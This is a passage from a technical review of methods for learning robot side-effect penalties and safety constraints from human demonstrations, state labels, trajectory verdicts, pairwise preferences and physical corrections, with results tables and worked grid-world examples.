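- Training discourages the agent from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state more highly than the most similar demonstrated step. This stops a large task reward from drawing it into places that nobody has shown to be safe.

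The agent can still pass through unfamiliar states, and it learns to return to familiar ones.

Papadopoulos and Vouros used four simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark: navigating to a goal among obstacles, circling within boundaries, pressing buttons and pushing an object. A person recorded 40 demonstrations of each task with a keyboard. The baselines were ICRL, VICRL and SAC-GAIL. ICRL, from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), learns an explicit constraint function. VICRL estimates a probability distribution over constraints, and SAC-GAIL imitates the demonstrations. SAC is an ordinary reinforcement learner with no constraints. The table gives average task reward followed by average safety cost.

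| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 27.5 / 49.2 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 1.5 / 245.4 |
| ICRL, own settings | 23.2 / 62.6 | 28.4 / 177.9 | 0.3 / 222.0 | 0.0 / 203.1 |
| ICRL, VICRL's settings | −0.5 / 42.8 | 8.2 / 34.1 | −15.8 / 145.9 | 1.2 / 178.8 |
| VICRL | 21.9 / 63.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −9.1 / 55.8 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 0.8 / 88.0 |
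| SafeQIL | 5.3 / 34.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −0.6 / 57.2 |
| Human demonstrator | 11.4 / 0 | 24.3 / 0 | 14.1 / 0 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost on every task compared with SAC, by 30% on the goal task and 92% on the circle task. But its reward was 81% lower than SAC's on the goal task and negative on the button and push tasks. VICRL had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, though its reward collapsed on two of them. These rankings are uncertain because each average comes from only three training runs. On the button task, SafeQIL's cost had a standard deviation of 73, larger than its mean.

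The human demonstrator finished every task with a safety cost of zero and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of them. The demonstrations therefore contained safe and effective strategies that none of the algorithms learned.

SafeQIL generally did worse with more demonstrations. When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number from 40 to 320, its mean cost plus one standard deviation rose from 37 to 52 on the goal task, slightly above SAC's 51, and from 87 to 122 on the push task. They suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between sessions, so that the demonstrations paired similar states with conflicting actions. Consistent with this, the demonstrator's average reward on the push task rose from 7.5 to 9.0.

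SafeQIL is hard to use as a side-effect penalty because it penalises unfamiliarity rather than harm. It would treat a harmless detour as risky if nobody had demonstrated it. It also produces a policy instead of a separate function R_N, so a user could not change the slack without retraining the agent.

### Learning constraints without unsafe data

To find out what lies beyond the demonstrated routes, many methods let the agent explore or use recordings that may contain violations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, simulate the alternatives instead. Their method, CF-KKT, has four main steps:

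1. Learn from the demonstrations how actions change the state.
2. Take a stretch of 24 demonstrated steps, change the actions at random in 64 different ways, and simulate each result.
3. Keep the variations that would have earned more task reward than the demonstrator's own actions, including the estimated value of the state they end in.
4. Train a constraint function to mark these variations as forbidden and the demonstrations as allowed.

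An optimal demonstrator would have taken any better route that was allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with an exact simulation and an exact estimate of later rewards, every variation that earns more reward than an optimal demonstrator must break a constraint. The training also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the best solution to a constrained problem must satisfy. Roughly, if a small change would have earned the demonstrator more reward, a constraint must have prevented it.

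On the three-by-three grid, this reasoning gives evidence against the shortcut over the rug but not against the south edge, because the south edge is no better than the route people took. It therefore avoids the false alarm in Scobee and Sastry's method. However, it locates the harm less precisely, because step 4 raises the average score of a whole variation, including any harmless cells on it.

Zhang and colleagues first tested CF-KKT in four simulated mazes. They measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE, even though both baselines also had data that could include violations. When a planner used the learned maps, the share of time spent in forbidden regions was 14–21% with ICSDICE and 4–9% with CF-KKT. Even with the true map, the share was as high as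 6% in one maze because the controller cut across corners.

They then used five simulated walking and running robots with hidden limits on speed, position or joint movement. CF-KKT had fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five. The largest improvement was for a four-legged robot with a speed limit, which had 87.5 violating steps per 1,000 with ICSDICE and 2.8 with CF-KKT. The smallest was for a running robot that had to stay on one side of a line, which had 83.0 with ICSDICE and 54.3 with CF-KKT. On a two-legged walker, SMODICE had about half as many violations as CF-KKT but earned much less reward.

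In the robot tests, CF-KKT learned the constraints without unsafe data, but training the final policies may have involved some. For that step, Zhang and colleagues also used 200,000 recorded steps from a dataset that could include violations, after removing those that CF-KKT predicted to be unsafe. The experts were programs with a known objective. In the mazes, for example, a path planner found the shortest allowed route and a controller followed it. If a human demonstrator missed a shorter allowed route, CF-KKT would mark that route as forbidden.

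### When the detour has another explanation

These methods work best if the demonstrator has the same task goal as the robot and leaves the fastest route only to avoid harm, but people often leave it for other reasons.

A demonstrator may avoid part of a room out of habit. Someone who always walks along the north side will demonstrate that route 40 times out of 40, and the robot will become more confident that the south side is forbidden. Even agreement between people can be a coincidence in a small sample, since four people with no preference would all choose the same side one time in eight. Varying the starting point or blocking the usual route would give the robot more information than further repetitions.

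A demonstrator's limited skill can cause the same error. If a person can't steer a wide box through a narrow doorway, the robot may learn that the doorway is harmful. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* predicts that its method would probably invent constraints that make poor demonstrations look optimal. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In a simpler test, they estimated a single position limit for two robots, using one demonstration per robot. The true limit was −3.0 for both. They estimated −2.98 for one and −2.05 for the other, whose demonstration was further from meeting the conditions for an optimum.

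Random mistakes seem to do less damage than consistent ones. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions, the method no longer recovered the true constraint exactly, but the robot was as safe as the experts and earned more reward than they did. The coefficient β can account for random slips, but not for a person avoiding the same doorway every time. However, a single slip can make Scobee and Sastry's method miss a constraint. If one person accidentally pushes the box onto the rug, the algorithm can never forbid that cell, because it requires every demonstration to obey every constraint.

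Demonstrators may also have more time than the robot. Suppose the only route that avoids both a doormat and a wool rug adds ten moves, and a person with plenty of time takes it. The robot may correctly infer that both are worth avoiding, but with a slack of three moves it has to cross one of them. The demonstration doesn't show which is worse because the person never had to choose. A person with time to spare may also wander, and the robot will try to infer a reason for the aimless moves. Someone in a hurry may instead cross the doormat, making it look harmless.

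Demonstrators' choices would be more informative if they were told to use at most three extra moves. If they then crossed the doormat to spare the rug, the robot would learn that they minded crossing the rug more. It would need to record this as a ranking, because Scobee and Sastry's method would treat the same demonstration as proof that the doormat was allowed. Other doubts are easier to settle with a question. On the three-by-three grid, asking whether the robot may push the box along the south edge would show whether the four people were avoiding that edge or just happened to go north.

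## Having people label states or judge whole trajectories

In state annotation, people mark individual states as safe or unsafe, or give each one a score. They can do this without driving the robot or watching it work, for example by answering whether the box may go along the south edge. Each label applies to a situation, so a single label for "box on the wool rug" covers every push that puts the box there.

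To turn state labels into a penalty for actions, the robot can average over where each action might lead:

R_N(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) c(s′), summing over the possible next states s′,

where c(s′) is the penalty a person gave to state s′. If a push beside the rug slips onto it one time in five, and the rug has a penalty of 10, the push has a penalty of 2. The person never has to estimate how often the robot slips.

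The main drawback is the number of states. Even the small box problem has 450, so the robot has to choose which ones to ask about.

### Asking only about states that could change the route

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. In the time it has, it can take one of only two routes. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so ratings of those two foods can't affect its choice. It needs to ask about only two of the four foods, the apple and the corn.

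Their method, IDRL, keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and a set of policies that might be best. It chooses each question in two steps:

1. Find the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain.
2. Ask the question with the largest expected information gain about that difference.

Suppose a robot is choosing between two routes that cross the same three doormat cells. One also crosses two cells of rug, and the other crosses four cells of cork tile. The doormat cancels out, so the difference in penalty is 2R(rug) − 4R(cork). If the robot's beliefs about the surfaces are independent normal distributions with a variance of 25 each, the difference has a variance of 4 × 25 + 16 × 25 = 500. An exact answer about the cork would cut this to 100, one about the rug would cut it to 400, and one about the doormat would leave it at 500. The robot should therefore ask about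 the cork first, but a method designed to learn every surface equally well would not prioritize that question.

In one test, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program rated short clips of their behaviour. After 20 ratings, a swimming robot trained with IDRL fell short of the best achievable reward by 2.4, compared with 11.8 to 13.3 for the other methods. For a four-legged robot, the shortfall was 2.2, compared with 15 to 17.5. IDRL took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods, because it kept recomputing the candidate policies.

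The robot needs fewer answers because it leaves some things unlearned. If someone moves the furniture and a new route avoids the doormat, the robot will need the answer it skipped. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward that carries over to other environments. For side effects, the candidate policies should also be limited to those within the slack, since a label that concerns only routes the robot isn't allowed to take can't change the plan.

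### Judging situations that never happened

If a robot can ask only about places it has visited, it may have to dirty a rug before it can ask about rugs. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by having the person label imagined behaviour. Its method, ReQueST, trains a model to predict what each action would do, then uses the model to generate trajectories. The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and several classifiers learn from the labels.

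ReQueST invents four kinds of trajectory:

- ones on which the classifiers disagree most
- ones with the highest predicted reward, to catch bad behaviour that the classifiers wrongly approve of
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, to collect more examples of unsafe states
- ones that differ most from those already labelled.

In the rug example, a high-reward query would show a route that the robot predicts has no negative side effects. If the person sees that the route crosses a rug, they can correct the mistake before the robot moves.

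Reddy and colleagues tested this in a simple navigation task with a trap in one corner. During training, the agent started in the opposite corner, so methods that collected labels only on real behaviour rarely encountered the trap. Those methods learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time when they later started near the trap. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The researchers designed the task to favour imagined queries, and simulated users gave the labels, so the result shows what the method can do in a suitable case.

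Unrealistic queries can also be hard to judge. ReQueST chooses a trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how useful the query is, p measures how realistic it is, and λ sets the weight on realism. In the navigation task, the method worked only when it could invent impossible jumps across the map. In an image-based car-racing game, it worked best when every query was physically possible.

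A more serious limitation of imagined queries is that the predictive model can show only what it has learned to predict, and side effects are by definition missing from the agent's model. If the data contained no dirty rugs, the query will show a box on a clean rug, and the person will have to imagine the dirt. If the data came from random exploration, as in these experiments, the robot may have already caused the harm while collecting the data. Reddy and colleagues suggest using records of past failures instead, and point out that one predictive model can be reused for many later tasks.

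### One verdict for a whole trip

Watching a trip and saying whether anything went wrong takes much less work than labeling every moment of it. But the robot then has to infer which moment the person objected to, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

Suppose the robot makes a ten-step trip. It pushes the box over bare floor for five steps, through a doorway at step 6, over a rug at step 7, and over bare floor again for the last three. The person marks the trip unsafe because of step 7. If the robot then labels all ten steps unsafe, nine of the labels are wrong.

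More trips can correct many of these errors. Suppose the robot makes two such trips and three clean ones, all ten steps long. One of the clean trips goes through the doorway and then around the rug, while the other two stay on bare floor.

| Surface | Steps in unsafe trips | Steps in safe trips | Share from safe trips | Learned label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare floor | 16 | 29 | 64% | safe | safe |
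| Doorway | 2 | 1 | 33% | unsafe | safe |
| Rug | 2 | 0 | 0% | unsafe | unsafe |

The learned labels follow the rule in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* by Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), which marks a state unsafe if fewer than half of its appearances come from safe segments. A segment can be a whole trajectory or part of one, and the person marks it unsafe if it contains any unsafe state.

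Chirra and colleagues reach this rule by simplifying a more exact one. If p_t is the probability that step t is safe, the probability that a ten-step trip is unsafe is 1 − p₁p₂…p₁₀, because one unsafe step makes the whole trip unsafe. The product becomes extremely small on long trips, which makes training unstable. With p_t = 0.9 throughout, it is 0.35 after ten steps but about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ after 1,000. They therefore use (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀) instead, which is the probability that every step is unsafe. In practice, they copy the trip's verdict to each step and train an ordinary classifier.

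With correct verdicts and enough data on every state, the method provably never underestimates harm. A policy that keeps the learned cost (this literature's word for a penalty) within its limit therefore keeps the true cost within it too. But if the person overlooks the dirt on one of the two rug crossings in the example, the rug's share rises to 50% and the rule marks the rug safe.

Overestimates can also be hard to correct. Two more clean trips through the doorway would raise its share to 60%, but a robot that has learned to treat the doorway as harmful will avoid it, so it won't make those trips. Chirra and colleagues suspect this kind of loop made their agents too cautious when they kept only recent feedback.

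The RLSF algorithm reduces the number of questions by asking for feedback only on trips that contain enough new states. It groups similar states together and counts a group as new if no trip shown to the person has included it. The questions become rarer as the robot runs out of new states to visit. In one comparison, this worked better with about 1,950 trips than random or uncertainty-based selection did with 2,000. However, a robot whose sensors can't distinguish a new rug from the floor would not count the rug as new, so it would not ask about it.

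The researchers compared RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that is given the true penalties and weights them more heavily whenever they exceed the agent's limit. On seven of 11 tasks, RLSF earned roughly 80% or more of the reward of PPO-Lagrangian's best run. A two-legged walking robot earned 94% of that reward after verdicts on about 4,170 whole trips of 1,000 steps each. A robot that had to circle without leaving a safe zone earned 80% after verdicts on 890 trips, but it broke the rule in 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% when the penalties were known.

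On tasks with small obstacles, the researchers went back to labelling every step, because each contact was too brief to identify from a single label for the whole trip. They also labelled every step in the driving task, because the untrained car was unsafe so often that almost every long segment would have been marked unsafe. One of the obstacle tasks used 7,892 trips of 1,000 steps, or up to 7.9 million labels. A script supplied all of them, as there were too many for a person to do.

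### Finding the step to blame

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) returns to the more exact rule. Its model gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors up to any point is the probability that the trajectory is still acceptable. A harmless step should therefore have a factor near 1 and a harmful one a factor near 0. To keep training stable on long trajectories, the model adds the factors' logarithms instead of multiplying the factors, and limits how low each logarithm can go.

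In the example, this rule can identify the doorway as harmless from the one clean trip through it, which leaves the rug as the explanation for both unsafe trips. Copying each trip's verdict to every step would show that the doorway is harmless only if at least as many clean trips as unsafe ones went through it.

The model converts each factor into a cost by taking its negative logarithm. Suppose it gives the rug step a factor of 0.05 and the other nine steps 0.99. The rug step then has a cost of 3.00 and each of the others about 0.01, so nearly all the cost is correctly assigned to the rug step. But the small errors on harmless steps add up. Low and colleagues require an estimated 90% of trips to be acceptable, and enforce this by limiting the average cost of a trip to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Ten harmless steps total about 0.10, just within the limit, but a harmless 13-step detour totals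 0.13 and exceeds it.

TraCeS can also use verdicts on part of a trip. If the trip was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation occurred in steps 21 to 40. This assumes that later actions can't undo a violation, which is reasonable when the violation is dirtying a rug and the robot doesn't clean it.

Because the model's cost depends on the trip so far, it can learn to account for harm that builds up. A person might accept four crossings of a delicate rug and reject the fifth, without stating a limit. However, the learned cost tends to peak when the total passes the hidden limit, so the fifth crossing would be assigned most of the cost even though all five did equal damage. The researchers describe the learned costs as useful for control but do not claim that they recover the true costs.

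TraCeS was tested on 12 simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. RLSF was given this limit, but TraCeS was not. The table gives average reward and cost for six of the tasks, followed by the number of labelled trajectories.

| Task | Known cost (PPO-Lagrangian) | RLSF | TraCeS | Labelled trips, RLSF | Labelled trips, TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 3,244 | 5,830 |
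| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 7,479 | 4,005 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 9,036 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 | 4,349 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,611 / 17.1 | 6,690 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 15,227 | 5,735 |

TraCeS kept its average cost below 25 on all six tasks, but it earned less reward than RLSF on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Its advantages over RLSF are therefore mainly that it usually needed fewer labelled trajectories and doesn't have to be given the cost limit.

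The label counts understate the work. They exclude the existing dataset on which both methods had already been trained. Each labelled trip on these tasks also came with a verdict every 20 steps, so a trip of 1,000 steps had 50. A person could supply all 50 by naming the first check that failed, but would have to watch closely enough to find it.

The researchers also ran a small test in which a person labelled 100 trajectories per training run by whether a running robot fell within 150 steps. TraCeS avoided falls more often than RLSF, but a fall is much easier to notice than a side effect such as a scuffed floor.

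### Asking which behaviour was safer

A person who can't say exactly how harmful a trip was may still find it easy to say which of two trips did more damage. In *Safe RLHF*, the best-known example of this approach, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to label each of a language model's responses as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. The workers then ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

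The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings train a separate cost model. The safe and unsafe labels fix the zero point of the cost, which rankings alone can't do. For each response y, training adds the loss −log σ(s·C(y)), where C is the learned cost and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. This pushes the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it.

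Workers agreed with each other somewhat more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (61.7%). Over three rounds of training, harmful responses from a small language model fell from 53.1% to 2.5% of the evaluation set. Some of this drop came from new prompts designed to provoke bad answers, but separating the questions also seems to have helped. When Dai and colleagues trained on overall preferences from the first round, helpfulness improved markedly, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

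A robot using this cost model would need to change it, because harmless behaviour has a negative cost and can cancel out harm when a planner adds up the costs along a route. For example, ten harmless steps at −2 and one ruinous step at 15 total −5, which looks better than doing nothing. Replacing every negative cost with zero would prevent this.

Safe RLHF limits the average cost over many responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that this gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit, and aims to provide one that holds with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average.

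Averages are also a problem because comparisons reveal the order of the costs but not their size. Suppose four trips have true costs of 5, 10, 15 and 70, and the limit on the average is 20. The true average is 25, so the robot should change its behaviour. A model that learned costs of 5, 10, 15 and 30 would rank the trips correctly and put each one on the right side of 20, but its average would be 15, so the robot would not change its behaviour.

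Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that a few trips often have very high costs, because one accident tends to lead to others. The standard comparison model, Bradley–Terry, tends to learn a more symmetric spread of costs and so underestimates the average. To correct this, they add a "dead zone" to training, which requires the model to put the cost of an unsafe trip above a margin δ instead of just above zero.

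They compared four methods on simulated robots. The table gives average reward followed by average cost. The first three tasks have a speed limit, and the others have obstacles.

| Task (cost limit) | Known cost | Dead zone | Standard comparisons | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.8 | 2,367 / 4.7 | 2,494 / 5.6 | 2,084 / 3.3 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.9 | 2,659 / 4.6 | 2,807 / 4.9 | 2,415 / 3.7 |
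| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.0 | 5,247 / 4.9 | 5,948 / 5.9 | 4,816 / 4.1 |
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

Standard comparisons exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. The dead zone stayed within the limit on all six, but with less reward. RLSF was far too cautious around obstacles, as expected from its tendency to overestimate harm.

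The dead zone makes unsafe trips look worse, but the model still can't learn from the comparisons how bad the worst one was, such as that the fourth trip had a cost of 70 and not 50. On two of the obstacle tasks, a margin of 1 worked best, while 0.1 was too small and 2 made the robot too cautious. Li and colleagues adjust the margin during training until the predicted share of unsafe trips matches the share that people report, but they assume that people make no mistakes. For a household robot, asking people to rate the few worst trips would be a more direct way to learn how bad they were.

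### Preferences that mix the task with safety

Most existing preference data comes from people who were asked which behaviour they preferred overall. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study whether a robot can infer a shared concern for safety from such answers when people want different things from the task.

They prove that a reward model trained on enough of the users' answers will score every safe trip above every unsafe one if all users care enough about safety. Suppose a trip has L steps and each user's task reward per step is between −m and m. If the penalty for an unsafe step is greater than 2Lm, every user prefers every safe trip to every unsafe one. For a ten-step trip with task rewards between −1 and 1 per step, the penalty has to be above 20.

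Mild side effects are unlikely to meet that condition. Many people would choose a fast delivery that leaves a faint mark on the doormat over a slow one that leaves none. The robot would then learn from their overall preferences that the mark is harmless, as it would from lenient approvals.

The learned reward also reflects the majority's goals for the task. If most of the people comparing trips want the box in the kitchen, the reward will favor trips to the kitchen as well as clean rugs, which doesn't help when the robot has to deliver to the lounge. Lin and Brown found this effect when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others.

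They also compared mixed preferences with preferences about safety alone, using simulated answers on six tasks. The scores are scaled so that a method with access to the true safety rule has a reward of 1, and a method that ignores safety has a cost of 1. Safety-only preferences gave an average reward of 1.04 and a cost of 0.01. Adding a reward learned from mixed preferences to the new task reward, with equal weights, gave a reward of 0.82 and a cost of 0.05.

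Lin and Brown's own method does better with mixed data. It learns a range of behaviours that different users would approve of, then lets the robot combine them to perform a new task. Its two versions had average rewards of 0.92 and 0.93 and costs of 0.02 and 0.03, and they were much less affected by an unequal mix of users. Like SafeQIL, however, the method produces no separate penalty. It makes sense for existing preference data, but anyone collecting new preferences should ask about safety separately.

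### When a state label is worth its price

State labels are worth collecting when each one applies to many states. If the penalty depends only on the surface under the box, one label each for bare floor, doormat and rug could be enough for the whole house. If it depends on exact positions and speeds among small obstacles, the robot may need millions of labels.

Judging whole trips is most efficient when nothing went wrong. One verdict that a ten-step trip was safe gives ten correct labels, so labeling each step would add nothing. When a trip is unsafe, nine of the ten steps may still be harmless, but identifying them takes more information. Verdicts on other trips may already provide it, unless two states always occur together. If every trip through the doorway also crosses the rug, no number of verdicts will show which one is unsafe, and a single label for the doorway is needed to distinguish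 them.

The robot doesn't have to ask about every step of an unsafe trip either. If the harm can't be undone, the robot can ask whether it had happened by the halfway point, and keep halving the remaining stretch until it finds the first harmful step. This takes at most four questions for a trip of ten steps, and at most ten questions for a trip of 1,000. If the trip was recorded, the person could point to the moment of harm and say how bad it was.

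## Teaching the agent a feature it lacks

If the robot's record of the moment a box went onto a rug leaves out the surface, it learns nothing about rugs, even when a person points to that exact moment. Pushing the box over a rug and pushing it over bare wood are then recorded as the same action in the same state, so the person appears to have given conflicting feedback.

### When different situations look identical

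Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this in 2022 by withholding features from the random forest that predicts the penalty. In the box problem, the forest received only whether the robot was pushing the box, so it lacked the surface. In the driving problem, it received the car's speed but not whether there was a puddle or a pedestrian nearby. A designer could easily omit these features because they don't affect how quickly the agent finishes its task. Without them, the agents in both problems became worse at avoiding side effects.

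More labels can't solve this problem. Suppose one push in ten is over a rug, with a penalty of 10, and the rest are harmless. The forest can't distinguish them, so it predicts the average, a penalty of about 1 for every push. A 10-move route over the rug then has a learned penalty of 10, and a 13-move route around it has one of 13, so the direct route looks better for side effects as well as for time. More labels would only bring the predicted penalty per push closer to 1, and the detour would still look worse.

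The car is slightly better off because its speed is part of what causes the side effect. It can learn that driving slowly is harmless and that driving fast sometimes does harm, but it can't learn where to slow down. Suppose its route has 20 cells, four of which are puddles, and its slack allows four slow moves. If the planner places the slow moves at random, the car will slow down for an average of 0.8 puddles and splash through the other 3.2.

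Giving the forest the box's coordinates would help in a single room, since the forest could learn the harmful cells one by one. But those labels would be wrong once someone moved the rug.

### Corrections that the known features can't explain

Contradictory labels can be a sign that the robot lacks a feature, but they also arise when two members of a household disagree about the doormat. Corrections allow a better test, because the robot can check whether any preference it can represent would have led a sensible person to make that correction.

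*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) develops this test for a robot arm. It uses the same model of human choice as Scobee and Sastry, but the cost is a weighted sum of the features the robot knows. Most methods fix the rationality coefficient β in advance, but here the robot estimates it together with the weights, so β also measures how well the known features explain what the person did. If β is close to zero for every possible set of weights, the person's behaviour looks random to the robot, which can then stop and ask for clarification.

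Trying every set of weights takes too long while someone is pushing the arm. For corrections, the robot instead compares the person's push, u, with u*, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of components in a push, and λ is the weight people place on their own effort. Suppose pushes have two components, λ is 1, and the only feature the robot knows is the height of a cup above the table. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes 3 units down and, by accident, 1 unit sideways. A push of 3 units straight down would have had the same effect on height, so β̂ = 2/(2 × (10 − 9)) = 1. Someone who wants the cup away from a laptop pushes 3 units down and 4 sideways. Most of this effort goes into something the robot can't represent, so the estimate is lower, at β̂ = 2/(2 × (25 − 9)) ≈ 0.06.

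After calibration on pushes with a known purpose, the robot converts β̂ into the probability that its features explain the push. The lower this probability, the less the robot changes its weights.

Twelve people tested the method by correcting a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, it ended up behaving significantly closer to the desired way with the new method than when it took every correction at face value. When it had the feature, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person meant.

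### A missing feature or a careless person?

Careless corrections also lower the robot's estimate of β. Bobu and colleagues examined the difference with 12 other people, who guided the arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations clearly pointed to the laptop feature. The other two carelessly brought the cup too close to the laptop, which made the robot less confident when all 12 were combined. The most likely β fell to about 1, from about 100 for a single good demonstration, but the robot still identified the right feature.

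When people were asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which depended on a feature the robot lacked, the robot's belief was at the lowest values of β and spread almost evenly over all possible weights. Combining the demonstrations made those low values even more likely. More data therefore helps distinguish a careless person from a missing feature, since the robot tends to learn a careless person's preference but can't learn one it has no way to represent.

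Someone acting at random would also produce an even spread at the lowest β, so it helps to check whether the unexplained behaviour is consistent. Suppose the robot knows only about route length, and a person sends it on a 13-move detour instead of a 10-move direct route. The model gives the detour a probability of about 5% with β = 1 and 50% with β = 0, so one detour suggests a low β. But if the person chooses the detour on all of ten trips, even β = 0 is a poor explanation, because random choices would produce this only about one time in 1,000. The person is following some rule that the robot can't represent, although it might be a habit rather than a concern about harm.

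The test can miss a feature that is correlated with one the robot knows. When people started from a different position, some routes that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. If a rug always lies beside a doormat, a robot that knows only about doormats may attribute a person's feedback to the doormat and never ask about the rug. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as robots become able to represent more preferences, because it will be easier to find one that seems to explain each correction.

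### Building the feature from traces

Once a robot knows that it lacks a feature, it could ask for more demonstrations of the task. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, argue that it should ask the person to teach the feature directly. Their method, FERL, works as follows:

1. The person corrects the robot, and the robot estimates β. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual. If it is below the threshold, the robot asks for help.
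2. The person gives several feature traces. In each one, they guide the robot from a state where the feature is strongly present to one where it is absent, so that the feature steadily decreases along the way.
3. The robot turns the traces into pairs of states and trains a neural network, φ, to give the earlier state in each pair a higher value.
4. It adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero, then uses the original correction to update the weights.
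5. It plans a new route.

For example, suppose the robot's raw data include the positions of the box and the rug, but its features say nothing about rugs. The person gives a trace of four states:

| State | Position of the box |
|---|---|
| s₀ | middle of the rug |
| s₁ | edge of the rug |
| s₂ | bare floor, one cell from the rug |
| s₃ | bare floor, three cells from the rug |

Every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one, which gives six ordered pairs: (s₀, s₁), (s₀, s₂), (s₀, s₃), (s₁, s₂), (s₁, s₃) and (s₂, s₃). A trace of m states gives m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so a 31-state trace gives 465. The person doesn't have to assign a number to any state.

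For each ordered pair (s, s′), training adds the same comparison loss as for corrections:

−log σ(φ(s) − φ(s′))

If an untrained network gives all four states the same value, the total loss over the six pairs is 4.16. If training changes the values to 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the loss falls to 2.88. Because the loss depends on probabilities rather than strict rules, the network can still learn from a trace in which the person briefly moves the wrong way.

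Ordering alone doesn't put different traces on the same scale. The network could give one trace values from 0.9 down to 0.5 and another values from 0.4 down to 0, even if both started in the middle of the rug. FERL therefore also pairs the starting states of different traces with each other, and does the same with their final states. For these pairs, it adds

−log σ(φ(s) − φ(s′)) − log σ(φ(s′) − φ(s)),

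which is smallest when the two values are equal. Ten traces give only 90 such pairs, compared with thousands of ordered ones, so the researchers included each of them several extra times and increased its weight in the loss. If a trace can't start at the highest value or end at the lowest, the person can say roughly how strongly the feature is present.

To update the reward, the robot adds up each feature along its planned route, τ, and along the corrected route, τ_H. With weights that act as costs, the update is

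θ′ = θ − α(Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)),

where Φ is the total for each feature and α is the step size. Suppose the new feature totals 3 on the planned route and 0 on the corrected one, and α is 0.5. Its weight rises from 0 to 0 − 0.5 × (0 − 3) = 1.5. Only the feature that changed most gets a new weight, so the correction doesn't alter what the robot had already learned about the others. In a side-effect penalty, the new feature would go into R_N.

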